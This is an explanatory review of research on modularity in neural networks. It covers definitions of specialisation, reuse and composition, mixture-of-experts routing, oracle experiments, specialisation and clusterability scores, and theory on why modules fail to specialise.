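# Whether Neural Networks Learn Reusable, Composable Modules, and How to Measure It

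## What counts as a module, as reuse and as composition

A system is modular if it divides into parts that each have their own job. Programmers usually build software this way. For example, they write one routine for sorting a list, and every other part of the program that needs a sorted list uses that routine. Artificial neural networks, which underlie most modern artificial intelligence, instead acquire their abilities by training on examples, and nobody writes routines into them. Researchers disagree about whether training still produces something like routines, meaning parts that a network can reuse and combine. *Sparse Competition during Training For the Emergence of Specialized Modules* (2026) says that a network can reach high accuracy either through localised computations that it reuses or through opaque heuristics spread throughout it. The two kinds of network could give identical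 answers on familiar problems, so those answers alone may not show whether a network has learned reusable parts.

### Units, weights and modules

A neural network consists of layers of units, also called neurons. Each unit multiplies the numbers it receives by weights, adds up the products and passes the sum through a simple non-linear function. The result, called the unit's activation, goes to units in the next layer. Training starts from random weights and repeats the same steps many thousands of times. The network processes examples, a loss function measures how far its outputs are from the right answers, and gradient descent shifts the weights slightly to reduce this error. The procedure contains no instruction to handle subtasks separately, for example by putting addition in one part of the network and multiplication in another when the network has to do both.

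A module is a part of a network that someone proposes as the unit performing one function, though the proposal may be wrong. In *Modularity in Deep Learning*, Sun and Guyon (2023) found no definition that all fields accept. They also pointed out that nearly every network is modular to some degree, since a layer, a block of layers or the whole network can count as a module.

Some networks are designed to have modules. *Modular Deep Learning* (Pfeiffer, Ruder and colleagues, 2023) describes these systems as having modules, a router that decides which modules process a given input, and a rule that merges the outputs of the active ones. Engineers can fix the router's choices in advance or let it learn them. A "hard" router switches modules on or off, while a "soft" router runs all of them and weights their outputs. A router can also choose repeatedly, so that each module works on the output of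 the one before. Choosing one of ten modules at each of three steps gives a thousand possible paths. Learning the modules and the routing together is difficult. *Routing Networks and the Challenges of Modular and Compositional Computation* (Rosenbaum, Cases and colleagues, 2019) describes a common failure called module collapse. A module that happens to do slightly better early on receives more inputs and improves through the extra training, so the router favors it even more and eventually stops using the others.

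An ordinary network has no partitions of this kind. Modules may still form as a by-product of training, but researchers then have to find them. One candidate is a subnetwork, which is what remains of a trained network after some of its weights are set to zero. In *Are Neural Nets Modular?*, Csordás, van Steenkiste and Schmidhuber (2020) look for modules among weights rather than units alone, because a unit may do little more than pass a signal along, and two computations can use the same units but different weights. Researchers who study language models more often look for a circuit, a small set of components and connections that accounts for a model's behaviour on one task.

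### Four properties that come apart

People who call a network modular may have any of four properties in mind.

- A module is *specialised* to the degree that it serves a different function from the other modules.
- It is *self-contained* if it performs its function without the rest of the network, and if removing it harms no other function.
- The network *reuses* it if the same module performs the same function wherever the network needs that function.
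- Modules are *composable* if the output of one can feed into another so that together they solve a larger task.

A slightly elaborated version of an example from Csordás and colleagues separates these properties well. A network must compute both a × b and (c + d) × e. The experimenter wrote the expressions and therefore knows the correct division into subtasks, called the ground-truth decomposition, which uses addition once and multiplication twice. The tidy solution has one adder and one multiplier. For the first expression, a and b go to the multiplier. For the second, c and d go to the adder, and the sum and e go to the same multiplier. This network has all four properties.

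Now suppose that training produces two multipliers, one for each expression. The network still specialises, because each part has a single job, and it still composes, because the adder feeds a multiplier. But it reuses nothing, because it has learned multiplication separately for each expression, and training on one does not help with the other.

A network could also use many of the same weights for both expressions without composing anything. It could map c, d and e directly to the answer of the longer expression, without computing a sum along the way. Csordás and colleagues note in a footnote that a compositional solution may fail to reuse a module, and that weights can be used several times without any composition.

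A part can be specialised without being self-contained. A multiplier might be active only during multiplication but depend on a steady signal from the adder as a reference level. Recordings of its activity would show specialisation, yet deleting the adder would also ruin a × b. Composability can also fail. If the multiplier reads numbers as pairs of digits and the adder outputs its sums in some other code, each works alone but the multiplier cannot use the adder's sums.

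In this example, a network that multiplies twice and then adds would be equally correct, since (c + d) × e equals c × e + d × e. Even an arithmetic task therefore does not always determine which parts to expect. *Sparsity-driven emergence of functional modularity in multitask neural networks* (2026) uses a task with the same ambiguity as a practical test of composability. It takes parts from one trained network and connects them, without retraining, to compute a(a + b), which can be computed as a sum followed by a product or as a square plus a product (a² + ab).

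Most modern networks repeat the same block design many times, with different weights in each copy. *The Generalist Brain Module* (2025), a review of networks with repeated parts, distinguishes this from using one module with the same weights in several positions. Only repeating the same weights is reuse in the sense that matters for the two multipliers, because when only the design is copied, each copy has to learn its function separately.

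### Wiring and function

Structural modularity means dense connections within groups of units and sparse connections between groups. Functional modularity means that different parts of a network perform different functions, however they are wired. *Dynamics of specialization in neural modules under resource constraints* (Béna and Goodman, 2025) tests whether functional modularity can be inferred from structural modularity.

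They built small networks from two groups of 25 units and showed each group its own image of a handwritten digit. The correct answer depended on the digits and on whether both were odd or both even, so the groups needed to exchange only about one bit of information. The experimenters then varied p, the fraction of possible connections between the groups that were present. The usual score for structural modularity, Q, measures how much more the connections cluster within groups than they would in random wiring. In this design Q = (1 − p) / (2(1 + p)), which ranges from 0 when the groups are fully connected to each other to 0.5 when they are unconnected. Even when Q was above 0.4, with fewer than one in nine of the possible connections between groups present, the groups specialised only weakly. Specialisation rose sharply only when Q was close to 0.5. These are toy networks, but they are enough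 to show that modular wiring does not guarantee separate functions.

Finding that neurons are not specialised also doesn't show that the computation is not modular. Saha, Bergen and Khosla (2026) argue in *Neural networks are more modular than single neurons suggest* that the two claims differ because separate functions can occupy separate patterns of joint activity across the same neurons.

### Ablation, weight masks and double dissociation

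Ablation means removing part of a network, or overwriting its activity, to see which abilities suffer. Han, Andreas and colleagues (2026) did this in *Modular Cognitive Architecture Emerges in Large Language Models*, using six language models and 46 tasks from four domains: language, formal reasoning, social reasoning and physical reasoning. For each task, they identified the 0.1% of neurons that mattered most, replaced those neurons' activations with ones from an altered version of the problem, and tested the model on the other tasks. Accuracy fell by an average of 25.9 percentage points on tasks in the same domain and 2.5 on tasks in other domains. This is good evidence of specialisation, but it does not show whether the network reuses computations, because two arithmetic tasks may depend on the same neurons without those neurons performing the same step in both.

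A weight mask is a list of zeros and ones that marks which weights of a trained network to keep. Csordás and colleagues freeze the weights, pick a target task such as addition, and train the mask to keep as few weights as possible while the network still performs the task. The remaining subnetwork is the candidate module. Inverting the mask removes exactly those weights, which shows whether the network can still perform another task without them.

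In a double dissociation, ablating part A harms task A but not task B, and ablating part B does the reverse. One ablation alone proves little, because task A may be harder, in which case any damage would affect it first. Saha and colleagues call the double dissociation the gold standard for modularity in neuroscience, where the method began in studies of patients with brain injuries.

Double dissociation is a fallible standard for modularity. Plaut (1995), in *Double Dissociation Without Modularity*, found a double dissociation between concrete and abstract words after damaging a network that pronounced words by way of their meanings and had no separable components. McClelland and Lupyan, in *Double dissociations never license simple inferences about underlying brain organization*, attribute this to the concrete words having more features of meaning. Those words therefore relied more on one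 set of connections and the abstract words more on another, though neither set was a module for a kind of word.

McClelland and Lupyan added their own case, a single network that learned English past tenses and, when intact, got every regular and irregular verb right. With 80% of its connections removed before training, it scored 75% on regular verbs and 22% on irregular ones. When the regular ending was missing from 60% of its training examples, it scored 38% and 97%. The second impairment changed the training examples rather than removing part of the network, so this case bears less directly on the ablation of trained networks than Plaut's does. Still, both cases suggest that a double dissociation can establish only that two tasks depend unequally on two parts, not that each part performs one function.

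### Why anyone wants these properties

The promised benefits of modularity depend on different properties, and a network may deliver one benefit without the others.

Learning from less data requires reuse. If one multiplier serves both expressions, every example of either kind trains it. Csordás and colleagues note that the shared multiplier is also trained on larger numbers than a × b alone would supply, because when a, b, c and d come from the same range, the sum c + d covers a wider one. *Breaking Neural Network Scaling Laws with Modularity* (Boopathy, Jiang and colleagues, 2024) shows that, in theory, the number of examples an ordinary network needs to learn a modular task grows exponentially with the task's dimension, while the number a modular network needs does not grow with dimension.

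Reducing interference requires specialisation, meaning that different functions use different weights, so that training on one function cannot overwrite another. This conflicts with reuse. Rosenbaum and colleagues describe the conflict as a trade-off between transfer and interference. Weights shared by many tasks learn from more data, but the updates from different tasks may cancel out. A network avoids the trade-off only if it shares weights where the operation is the same and separates them where it differs, which is a much stronger requirement than having parts.

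Specialised parts make a network easier to interpret only if they are also self-contained. If a part supports five other functions besides multiplication, labelling it "the multiplier" does not help anyone predict the network's behaviour. Self-contained parts also matter for repairs. Sun and Guyon observe that one learned behaviour can be changed without damaging the rest only if the behaviours are separable.

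A network needs both composability and reuse to handle new combinations. Compositional generalisation is correct performance on new combinations of parts that each occurred in training. Pfeiffer and colleagues give the example of dependency parsing (working out which words in a sentence depend on which) in Guaraní, a South American language with no annotated data for the task. Researchers can train one module on Guaraní and another on parsing, then join them to parse Guaraní, a combination that neither module was trained on.

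Modular designs also save computation, even with none of the four properties, as long as a router leaves most of the network idle on each input.

### From 1991 to sparse language models

Work on built-in modules goes back to 1991, when Jacobs, Jordan and colleagues proposed the mixture of experts in *Adaptive Mixtures of Local Experts* as a remedy for interference. Several small "expert" networks receive the same input, and a gating network, or router, determines how much each one counts. Earlier versions measured the error of the experts' blended output, so each expert learned to correct the error the others left, and many experts contributed to every case. Jacobs and colleagues changed the error function so that each expert had to produce the whole answer alone. Training then tended to assign each case to one expert.

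To learn to distinguish four vowels, a mixture of four experts needed an average of 1,124 passes through the training data, while an ordinary network of similar size needed 2,209. Both classified 90% of the test cases correctly. Some experts handled one pair of easily confused vowels and some handled the other, and only two or three experts stayed in use.

Later researchers built networks that assemble modules to suit each question, and others put mixtures of experts inside the layers of language models, mostly to scale them up. Sun and Guyon cite the Switch Transformer, which has 1.6 trillion parameters (weights and other learned numbers) but uses only a small fraction of them on any input. In July 2026 the Chinese company Moonshot AI released Kimi K3, a mixture of experts with 2.8 trillion parameters. According to Xinhua's *China reshapes global AI landscape with trillion-parameter open-weight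 models* (2026), it is the largest model whose weights anyone may download.

The experts in these models need not resemble the vowel experts of 1991. *DeepSeek-V4* (2026), the technical report on another large Chinese model, describes a router that picks some experts for each token (a word or piece of a word), other experts that all tokens share, and a mechanism that keeps the load even. In several early layers, a fixed formula rather than a learned router assigns each token to its experts, using the token's identification number. Those experts are modules by construction, but tokens are assigned to them without regard to what each expert does.

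## Modular networks trained on data with known rules

When researchers generate training data from written rules, they know which functions should be split among a network's modules. They can build a network with one module per rule, train it, and check whether each rule ends up with its own module. The experts in a large language model are hard to evaluate this way because nobody has a list of the functions that should be split among them.

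### A contest with an oracle

Mittal, Bengio and Lajoie (2022), in *Is a Modular Architecture Enough?*, did this with about 20,000 networks. Every example in their data has an input x and a label c, which says which of R rules turns x into the correct answer y. If x is the pair (1, 2) and c chooses between addition and multiplication, for instance, y is either 3 or 2. The rules in the experiments were even simpler. In the most basic version, x is a pair of random numbers, and each rule has its own two coefficients, a and b:

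y = a(c) × x₁ + b(c) × x₂

Two other versions use sequences. In the version for attention, the look-up mechanism in language models, each item has a rule that determines which two other items to look up and how to combine their contents. In the version for recurrent networks, which carry a state from step to step, the rule at each step determines how the state changes. Some networks had to predict y and others only its sign.

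The experiment compared four kinds of model with roughly equal numbers of parameters.

- *Monolithic* is a single network that receives x and c.
- *Modular* has R modules. Each receives x and c and produces an answer and a confidence score. The output is an average of the answers, weighted by confidence.
- *Modular-op* is the same, except that the weights depend on c alone, so nothing in x can mislead the routing.
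- *GT-Modular* (for "ground truth") is an oracle. The experimenters fix its routing so that each rule activates its own module and no other.

Given enough capacity, each model on this list can imitate the next one down. A Modular network could therefore do what GT-Modular does, so if it performs worse, the cause is its training rather than its architecture.

The experiments covered 2 to 32 rules and five network sizes, with five random sets of rules and five random starts for each setting. GT-Modular did best in 61.4% of the comparisons, Modular-op in 20.5%, Monolithic in 10.8% and Modular in 7.3%. When Mittal and colleagues compared only the Modular and Monolithic networks, Modular won 59.6% of the time, often by a small margin. Modular probably came last among the four because the models with better routing won wherever modules helped. Monolithic networks could still come first on tasks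 with few rules, where modules helped little. GT-Modular's advantage was largest when there were many rules.

The design may understate the benefits of modularity. One of the main benefits people expect is learning from fewer examples, but every training step used fresh data, so no network ran short of examples. Mittal and colleagues also used generic training settings rather than tuning them for each model.

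Later experiments with oracles mostly agree, with one clear exception. *MoE Routing Testbed* (2026) reports that, in small mixtures of experts trained on a mix of clearly separable domains, a reference router that assigns experts by domain outperformed every learned router tested. *More Experts, Worse Dynamics* (2026) shows that correct routing does not guarantee better performance, using models of systems that switch between chaotic, oscillatory and noisy regimes. A model whose router received the true regime labels throughout training predicted the chaotic regime much better, but it did worse on the two easier regimes, and its overall error was higher than that of a single expert.

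Learned routing can also succeed when the problem is small enough. In *Structure Aware Neural Architecture Search for Mixture of Experts* (2026), a procedure alternated between assigning data to experts and updating the experts. After 20 rounds, it had split 20 clusters of points between two experts exactly as the oracle did. The experts could differ in architecture, so each could be better suited to one kind of cluster.

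### Five scores for collapse and specialisation

Accuracy alone does not show how a network divides its work, so Mittal and colleagues proposed five scores. All five assume R rules and R modules, and 0 is the best value for each. Every score except the last, Adaptation, also assumes that the rules are equally common. Below, p(m) is module m's average share of the activation. The table A has a row for each rule and a column for each module, and each entry is the probability that the module is active when the rule applies.

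Two scores measure module collapse.

- Collapse-Avg = R/(R − 1) × Σₘ max(0, 1/R − p(m)). It adds up how far each underused module falls short of an equal share.
- Collapse-Worst = 1 − R × minₘ p(m). It depends only on the least used module and reaches 1 if that module is never active.

The other three measure specialisation.

- Alignment = min_P d(A, P). P ranges over all tables that pair each rule with exactly one module, and d is a normalised sum of the absolute differences between the entries. The score is the distance from A to the nearest perfect division of labour.
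- Inverse Mutual Information = 1 − (1/log R) × Σ p(m, r) log[p(m, r) / (p(m) p(r))], where the sum runs over all pairs of module m and rule r. The sum is the mutual information between modules and rules, meaning how much one learns about the rule from seeing which module is active.
- Adaptation = E[Σᵢ |p(r̂ᵢ) − q(m̂ᵢ)|]. Here the experimenters make some rules more common than others, sort the rules by frequency p and the modules by use q, and compare the two lists position by position. E is the average over many random choices of the frequencies.

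Suppose two rules are equally common, and the first activates the two modules with probabilities (0.9, 0.1) and the second with probabilities (0.2, 0.8). Module 1 then has an average share of (0.9 + 0.2)/2 = 0.55, and module 2 has 0.45. Collapse-Worst is 1 − 2 × 0.45 = 0.10, so there is hardly any collapse.

The four joint probabilities are 0.45, 0.05, 0.10 and 0.40, which give mutual information of about 0.40 bits. The maximum for two rules is 1 bit, so Inverse Mutual Information is about 0.60. The score penalises even occasional use of the wrong module heavily, so it looks poor although the modules handle their own rule 80% to 90% of the time. If both modules were right 90% of the time, it would still be 0.47.

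Measuring adaptation requires data in which some rules occur more often than others. If the first rule makes up 30% of the data and the second 70%, the modules' shares become 0.41 and 0.59. Each module's share differs from the corresponding rule's share by 0.11, for a total difference of 0.22.

The table compares this example with three simple patterns. For Alignment, it divides the sum of differences by 2R, the largest value possible.

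| Pattern of use | Collapse-Avg | Collapse-Worst | Alignment | Inverse Mutual Information |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One module per rule | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Two rules, (0.9, 0.1) and (0.2, 0.8) | 0.10 | 0.10 | 0.15 | 0.60 |
| Two rules, (0.5, 0.5) for both | 0 | 0 | 0.50 | 1 |
| Four rules, one module idle and another handling two rules | 0.33 | 1 | 0.25 | 0.25 |

The last two rows show why one score is not enough. Routing that doesn't depend on the rule produces no collapse, and a network with a dead module can still have a fairly good mutual information score.

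Collapse and poor specialisation both increased with the number of rules. Modular and Modular-op networks specialised better than random routing would, but fell far short of the oracle. Modular-op did only slightly better than Modular even though it routed using only the rule label, so including x in the router's input explains little of the failure.

The way these networks combine answers may explain more. They were trained on the error of the blended output, and in the mixtures of experts that preceded Jacobs and colleagues' 1991 design, blending made experts cooperate rather than specialise. Mittal and colleagues left hard routing, which can avoid blending, for future work.

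### What the scores leave out

All five scores depend only on which modules are active and when, not on what the modules compute. Suppose the correct answer under the first rule in the example is 5. If both modules output 5, the combined output is 0.9 × 5 + 0.1 × 5 = 5. If module 1 outputs 4 and module 2 outputs 14, the combined output is still 0.9 × 4 + 0.1 × 14 = 5. The scores are the same in both cases, but in the second, module 1 is wrong whenever it is used alone, so it is not self-contained.

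*Sparse Competition during Training For the Emergence of Specialized Modules* describes image classifiers whose layers are divided into groups of neurons. In each layer, the group that responds most strongly to an image is the module chosen for it. An extra loss term rewards confident choices for each image and balanced use of the modules across images, so that a few modules don't end up handling most of them. This term uses no class labels, yet classes from the same broad category, such as dogs or vehicles, went to the same modules about three times as often as expected by chance.

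When only the chosen module ran during training, the network's accuracy stayed within about one percentage point of an ordinary network's. In a control, all modules ran during training, but only the chosen one ran during testing. The control's modules also looked specialised by class, but they depended on each other and did not work well alone. This study again measured specialisation by mutual information, here between an image's class and the chosen module. A high value evidently does not show that a module can work without the others.

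High scores can also come from a router that relies only on task labels. *Mixture-of-Experts with Gradient Conflict-Driven Subspace Topology Pruning for Emergent Modularity* (2025) tests an ordinary mixture of experts that received a task number with every image. Its experts specialised sharply, with one handling clothing, for example. When the experimenters removed the task numbers, the router treated all three tasks almost identically and stopped using the clothing expert. The same doubt applies to Modular-op, because its router receives only the label.

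Good scores may even count against reuse. In the basic version of the data, every rule is a weighted sum, and the rules differ only in their coefficients. A programmer would write one routine that takes the coefficients as inputs. A network that did the same would send every example to one module, and Collapse-Worst would be 1. A network with the "perfect" solution instead learns R separate copies of a weighted sum, like the network with two multipliers in the earlier example.

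One remedy is to add a measure of damage, as *CORTEX* (2026) does for language models. It pairs the mutual information between modules and knowledge domains with a score modelled on lesion studies in neuroscience. This score gives evidence about what a module contributes, but not about whether the module could work alone or whether the network reuses it.

### Why a module learns the wrong thing

The modular networks could have matched the oracle but did not, and there is still no general theory of why. *Towards a Statistical Understanding of Mixture-of-Experts* (2026) states that its analysis does not characterise the joint training of experts and router by gradient descent. In *On the Specialization of Neural Modules*, Jarvis, Klein and colleagues (2024) made the problem tractable by leaving out the router. They chose by hand which inputs and outputs each module connects to, then worked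 out what it would learn.

Their datasets describe an agent that has to reach an object. The smallest example has eight objects, one for each combination of large or small, square or circle, and red or blue. The input contains these three features, coded as +1 or −1, and an identifier, a separate input that is on only for that object. The output contains a series of left and right turns that depend on the features, and a memorised behaviour unique to the object. The researchers can vary the number of features in the input and output, the number of copies of the identifiers on each side, and the identifiers' strength, r.

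A network can learn to predict the turns from an object's features, or it can memorise the turns for each identifier. Both methods fit the training data, but only the first works for an object the network has never seen. Jarvis and colleagues call a mapping systematic if it predicts the turns from the features alone.

Their formal definition of systematic generalisation uses rank, the number of independent directions in which data vary. A network generalises systematically if it finds a part of the dataset with lower rank than the whole and learns it separately from the rest. The full dataset has rank 8 because every object has its own identifier, so a network has to see all eight objects to learn everything. The features alone have rank 3. Three randomly chosen objects are enough to learn the feature part unless two of them are exact opposites, such as a large red square and a small blue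 circle, so three are enough 57% of the time. Four are enough 91% of the time.

The learning itself happens in linear networks, which have no non-linear functions between layers. Such a network can compute only weighted sums, but its training has an exact mathematical description. One can break the relationship between inputs and outputs into modes, each of which links a pattern across the inputs to a pattern across the outputs. In a network with one hidden layer, the strength π of a mode at time t is

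π(t) = (λ/δ) / (1 − (1 − λ/(δπ₀)) × e^(−2λt/τ))

Here λ measures how strongly the two patterns go together in the data, δ is the variance of the input pattern, π₀ is the mode's small starting strength and τ is a time constant that depends on the learning rate. The strength stays near zero at first, then climbs and levels off at λ/δ. It climbs sooner for modes with a larger λ.

These datasets produce only three different values of λ. With three features, three copies of the identifiers in the input, one copy in the output and r = 1, the values are about 1.24, 0.41 and 0.22. The first mode carries the turns, and the network learns it about three times as fast as the second. Its input pattern contains identifiers as well as features, because both predict the turns perfectly in the training data. After training by gradient descent on all eight objects, the network takes 8/11 of each turn signal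 from the features and 3/11 from the identifiers.

Jarvis and colleagues proved three results for this family of datasets:

- An undivided network never learns a fully systematic mapping, whichever dataset in the family it trains on.
- Splitting the hidden layer by output, with one module for turns and one for memorised behaviours, helps but is not enough. The features no longer affect the memorised behaviours, but the identifiers still affect the turns.
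- A network becomes fully systematic if one module connects only features to turns and the other connects only identifiers to memorised behaviours.

An output split loses its benefit if it leaves any memorised behaviours with the module for turns. A module fails to specialise whenever its data contain a second cue that works just as well in training. The paper gives the example of a module meant to recognise red, which may learn to recognise Ferraris instead if many of its red training images show a Ferrari logo.

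"Fully systematic" is a strict standard, and a network that misses it can still generalise partly. If the undivided network above trains on seven of the eight objects, its turn signal for the eighth is 0.63 instead of 1, which is too weak but in the right direction. The theory also assumes small random starting weights. *A Theory of Initialisation's Impact on Specialisation* (2025) uses the same mathematics to study how starting weights affect specialisation, but between individual hidden neurons rather than between modules with separate tasks.

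A test with non-linear networks gave similar results. The networks received images of three handwritten digits and were trained to classify both each digit separately (30 output units) and the whole number from 0 to 999 (1,000 output units). In an undivided network, the error on the separate digits could not fall fully until the error on the whole numbers had also fallen, and neither output generalised well. In a network with two parallel streams, the stream for separate digits reached almost zero error on both training and test images. Both streams received the whole image, so the network was split only by output, which is insufficient according to the linear theory. The split probably worked here because the images contain no ready-made identifier for the whole number that the digit stream could use as a shortcut.

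### How much separation is enough

Jarvis and colleagues compared unconnected modules with undivided networks. Béna and Goodman studied the range in between, using their pairs of recurrent modules, each of which sees one handwritten digit. They found that specialisation stays weak until the modules are almost unconnected, but this result depends on how they measured specialisation.

They measured how strongly each module was linked to each digit and rescaled the result so that 0 means chance and 1 means a perfect link. A module's specialisation is its value for the first digit minus its value for the second. The network's score is half the absolute difference between the two modules' specialisations, so it is 1 when they specialise completely in different digits. For example, if one can read each module's own digit from its activity with 95% accuracy and the other digit with 55%, where chance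 is 10%, the network scores about 0.44.

Béna and Goodman measured the links in three ways:

- training a separate network to read the digit from one module's activity
- silencing one module and recording the loss of accuracy on each digit
- checking how similar a module's activity remained when one digit stayed the same and the other changed

All three scores followed the same pattern. That is reassuring, because activity and damage are different kinds of evidence.

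An earlier version of the work, Béna and Goodman's *Extreme sparsity gives rise to functional specialization* (2021), gives explicit thresholds. It used modules of 100 neurons and slightly different measures. On two of the measures, specialisation began to rise only when Q was above 0.49 (the maximum is 0.5). At that point, fewer than 1% of the possible connections between the modules were present, or about 100 out of 10,000 in each direction. A measure based on weight masks rose earlier, but not substantially until Q was around 0.4 (11% of the connections). At Q = 0.35 (about 18%), a network could have almost no specialisation.

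These thresholds seem less surprising given that the modules needed to exchange only one bit. Even 1% of the connections can carry far more than that, so modules that look well separated in the network's wiring may still have ample bandwidth between them. We probably can't infer much about larger networks or other tasks from the exact numbers.

The 2021 work also showed that a newly trained readout could recover the digits from a module's full activity even if the module's recurrent weights were random and untrained, so recovering them was not evidence of what the module had learned. To solve this, the researchers first passed the signal through five neurons, which could carry the identity of the digit but not much of the image.

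In the published study, Béna and Goodman found that specialisation depended on the number of neurons, the inputs and the data as well as the wiring. When both modules received both digits, the number of neurons mattered most, and modules specialised once they were too small for either to recognise both digits alone. When each module received only its own digit, the number of connections between them mattered most. Specialisation was weaker when the two digits were often the same, and stronger when the modules had to recognise letters from two different sets. Limited resources seem to encourage specialisation, at least in small networks, because a module with spare capacity can learn the whole task without relying on the other.

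Specialisation also changed while a network processed a single example. It dropped as soon as well-connected modules exchanged information. When one digit appeared before the other, the module that had not yet received its own digit began to represent the other module's digit. A single score taken at the end of processing would not capture these changes.

### When the experimenter supplies the parts

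In each of these studies, the researchers knew the right division of the task because they had made it. Mittal and colleagues also always gave their networks as many modules as there were rules. Their Alignment score requires this because it pairs each rule with exactly one module. If a network had twice as many modules and used two for each rule, for example one for positive inputs and one for negative inputs, the score would be undefined. They list unequal numbers of rules and modules, and rules that occur with unequal frequency, as problems for later work.

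Researchers who know the rules can also overlook other ways of dividing the work. When Béna and Goodman gave each module its own output and used the more confident module's answer, one module often ended up making all the decisions while the other supplied context. They acknowledge that this is arguably a form of specialisation, but it scored as a lack of specialisation on their measures because the deciding module had to recognise both digits. The reference router in *MoE Routing Testbed* carries a similar risk because it is based on the experimenters' view that data should be divided by domain. It is an upper bound only in the sense that it beat the learned routers they tried.

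These experiments involve almost no composition. In the basic version of the data from Mittal and colleagues, one rule produces the whole answer, so no module has to work on another's output. The recurrent version applies one rule after another, and the researchers tested the networks on sequences of new lengths. But training included every rule in random order, and they did not hold back particular combinations of rules for testing.

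Natural data has no rule label c, so nobody can build GT-Modular or fill in the table A. Mathematicians have looked for conditions under which training must recover modules that nobody specified in advance, but most researchers start with a trained network and look for parts in its connections and activity.

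## Scores computed from connections and activity

Researchers can read a network's weights and record its activity even when nobody can list its subtasks. Several groups have therefore borrowed methods from network science, the study of systems such as food webs and links between websites. These methods treat each unit as a point and each connection as a link, then look for groups with many links within each group and few between groups.

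### Two scores for a division

Béna and Goodman's score for structural modularity, Q, comes from this field. Newman and Girvan (2004), in *Finding and evaluating community structure in networks*, defined it as

Q = Σᵢ (eᵢᵢ − aᵢ²)

Here eᵢᵢ is the fraction of all connections that lie inside group i, and aᵢ is the fraction of all connection ends that belong to units in group i. If connections formed without regard to the groups, a fraction aᵢ² would fall inside group i, so Q measures the surplus over chance. Without subtracting aᵢ², putting every unit in one group would give a perfect score.

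The other common score is the normalised cut, or n-cut:

n-cut = Σᵢ W(i) / vol(i)

W(i) is the total weight of the connections that leave group i. The volume, vol(i), is the total weight of all connection ends in the group. A lower n-cut is better, and an n-cut of 0 means no connections run between groups. Dividing the n-cut by the number of groups gives the average share of a group's connection weight that leaves the group.

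For example, suppose the adder in the earlier arithmetic example has three units, all connected to one another, and the multiplier has three more. A single connection carries the sum from one to the other. Leaving out the inputs and outputs, there are seven connections of equal weight, with three inside each group, and each group has seven of the 14 ends. Then

Q = 2 × (3/7 − (1/2)²) ≈ 0.36

n-cut = 1/7 + 1/7 ≈ 0.29

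so one seventh of each group's connection weight leaves it. A bad division gets much worse scores. If the two units that link the groups swap places, Q falls to −0.21 and the n-cut rises to 1.43.

Adding a second multiplier, with three units and no connections to the other six, gives the network that learned multiplication twice. Q rises to about 0.57, and the average share of weight leaving a group falls from 14% to 10%. Both scores improve even though the network no longer reuses anything. Part of the rise in Q comes from having more groups, since Q for k equal and unconnected groups is 1 − 1/k, according to *An Information-Theoretic Approach to Network Modularity*. But a shared module also needs connections to every part that uses it, while separate copies can stay unconnected, so reuse can worsen both scores.

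Newman and Girvan warned that clustering algorithms divide any network into groups, even a completely random one. A score therefore means little unless it is compared with the score of a similar random network.

### Clusters in trained networks

*Pruned Neural Networks Are Surprisingly Modular* (2020) made this comparison for small image classifiers with four hidden layers of 256 units. The researchers trained the networks, then pruned them by gradually removing 90% of the connections. They used the absolute value of each remaining weight as the strength of that connection. Finding the division with the lowest n-cut is computationally infeasible, so they approximated it with spectral clustering. This method uses eigenvectors of a matrix built from the weights to place strongly connected units close together in a space, then groups nearby units.

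The researchers compared each network with 320 copies whose weights they had shuffled within each layer, so any difference in clusterability came from how the weights were arranged. A lower n-cut means a network is more clusterable. All ten networks trained on pictures of clothing had a lower n-cut than all their copies, and so did seven of the ten trained on handwritten digits. Only one of the ten trained on small greyscale photographs did, and five of those ten had a higher n-cut than all their copies.

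The differences were small. In the digit networks, about 50% of a group's connection weight was on connections to neurons outside the group, compared with 51% in the shuffled copies. The researchers described the networks as "still rather monolithic in an absolute sense".

*Clusterability in Neural Networks* (Filan, Casper and colleagues, 2021) extended this work to more kinds of network. It divided each network into 12 groups and usually compared it with 50 shuffled copies. Some of the networks were trained with dropout, which silences a random selection of units at each training step. The table converts the paper's average n-cuts into the share of connection weight that leaves a group.

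| Network | Weight leaving a group | After shuffling | Networks that beat all their copies |
|---|---|---|---|
| Digits, not pruned | 83.5% | 84.7% | 5 of 5 |
| Digits, pruned | 74.0% | 76.5% | 5 of 5 |
| Digits, pruned, with dropout | 69.6% | 77.1% | 5 of 5 |
| Digits, pruned, convolutional | 87.2% | 83.6% | 0 of 5 |
| Random images, memorised, pruned | 72.9% | 76.3% | 10 of 10 |
| Random images, too many to memorise, pruned | 77.8% | 77.7% | 0 of 10 |

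Convolutional networks, which apply the same small filters across a whole image, often failed the test. But six large ones that other researchers had trained on ImageNet, a collection of photographs, passed, with lower n-cuts than about 99% of their shuffled copies. A small difference was enough to pass. In ResNet-50, one of the six, 34.4% of the weight left a group, compared with 34.9% after shuffling.

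The n-cut can also be misleadingly low. Some networks scored close to zero because a few small groups of neurons had become almost disconnected from the rest. Filan and colleagues retrained these networks, since the score did not reflect the structure of the main part of each network.

The two most informative rows are for networks trained on images of random noise with random labels. Networks that could not learn the labels were no more clusterable than their shuffled copies, so training alone does not produce clusters. Networks that memorised 3,000 of these images were about as clusterable as networks that had learned to read digits. Random labels contain no subtasks for a network to separate, so clustering in the weights is not good evidence that a network has found the parts of its task.

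Filan and colleagues also looked for a link between clusters and subtasks, with mixed results. In one test, they used images of two digits side by side. In the first task, the digits were the same and the network had to name them. In the second, they could differ and the network had to give the last digit of their sum. Only the second task should benefit much from processing the halves separately. After pruning, networks trained on it beat their shuffled copies by 0.72 in n-cut, compared with 0.11 for the first task. With pictures of clothing instead of digits, the difference between the tasks was much smaller (0.41 and 0.35).

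Another test mixed digits with images of vertical lines that the network had to count. If different regions handled different kinds of image, the mixture should have produced a lower n-cut than either kind alone. The mixture's n-cut was 7.96, between 7.36 for lines and 8.88 for digits. The line images were very artificial, so this is only weak evidence against specialisation.

### Importance and coherence

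In *Quantifying Local Specialization in Deep Neural Networks*, Hod, Filan and colleagues (2021) tested whether clusters like these each do one job. They started from an ideal network in which every subtask is necessary, only one group of neurons performs it, and that group performs nothing else. Each group in such a network should have *importance*, meaning that removing it reduces accuracy, and *coherence*, meaning that its neurons respond to related features of the input.

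They clustered neurons by their weights or by how strongly their activity was correlated across images, and split clusters that spanned several layers. They compared each cluster with 19 random groups of the same size from the same layer. This control matters because silencing any large group of neurons is likely to do some damage.

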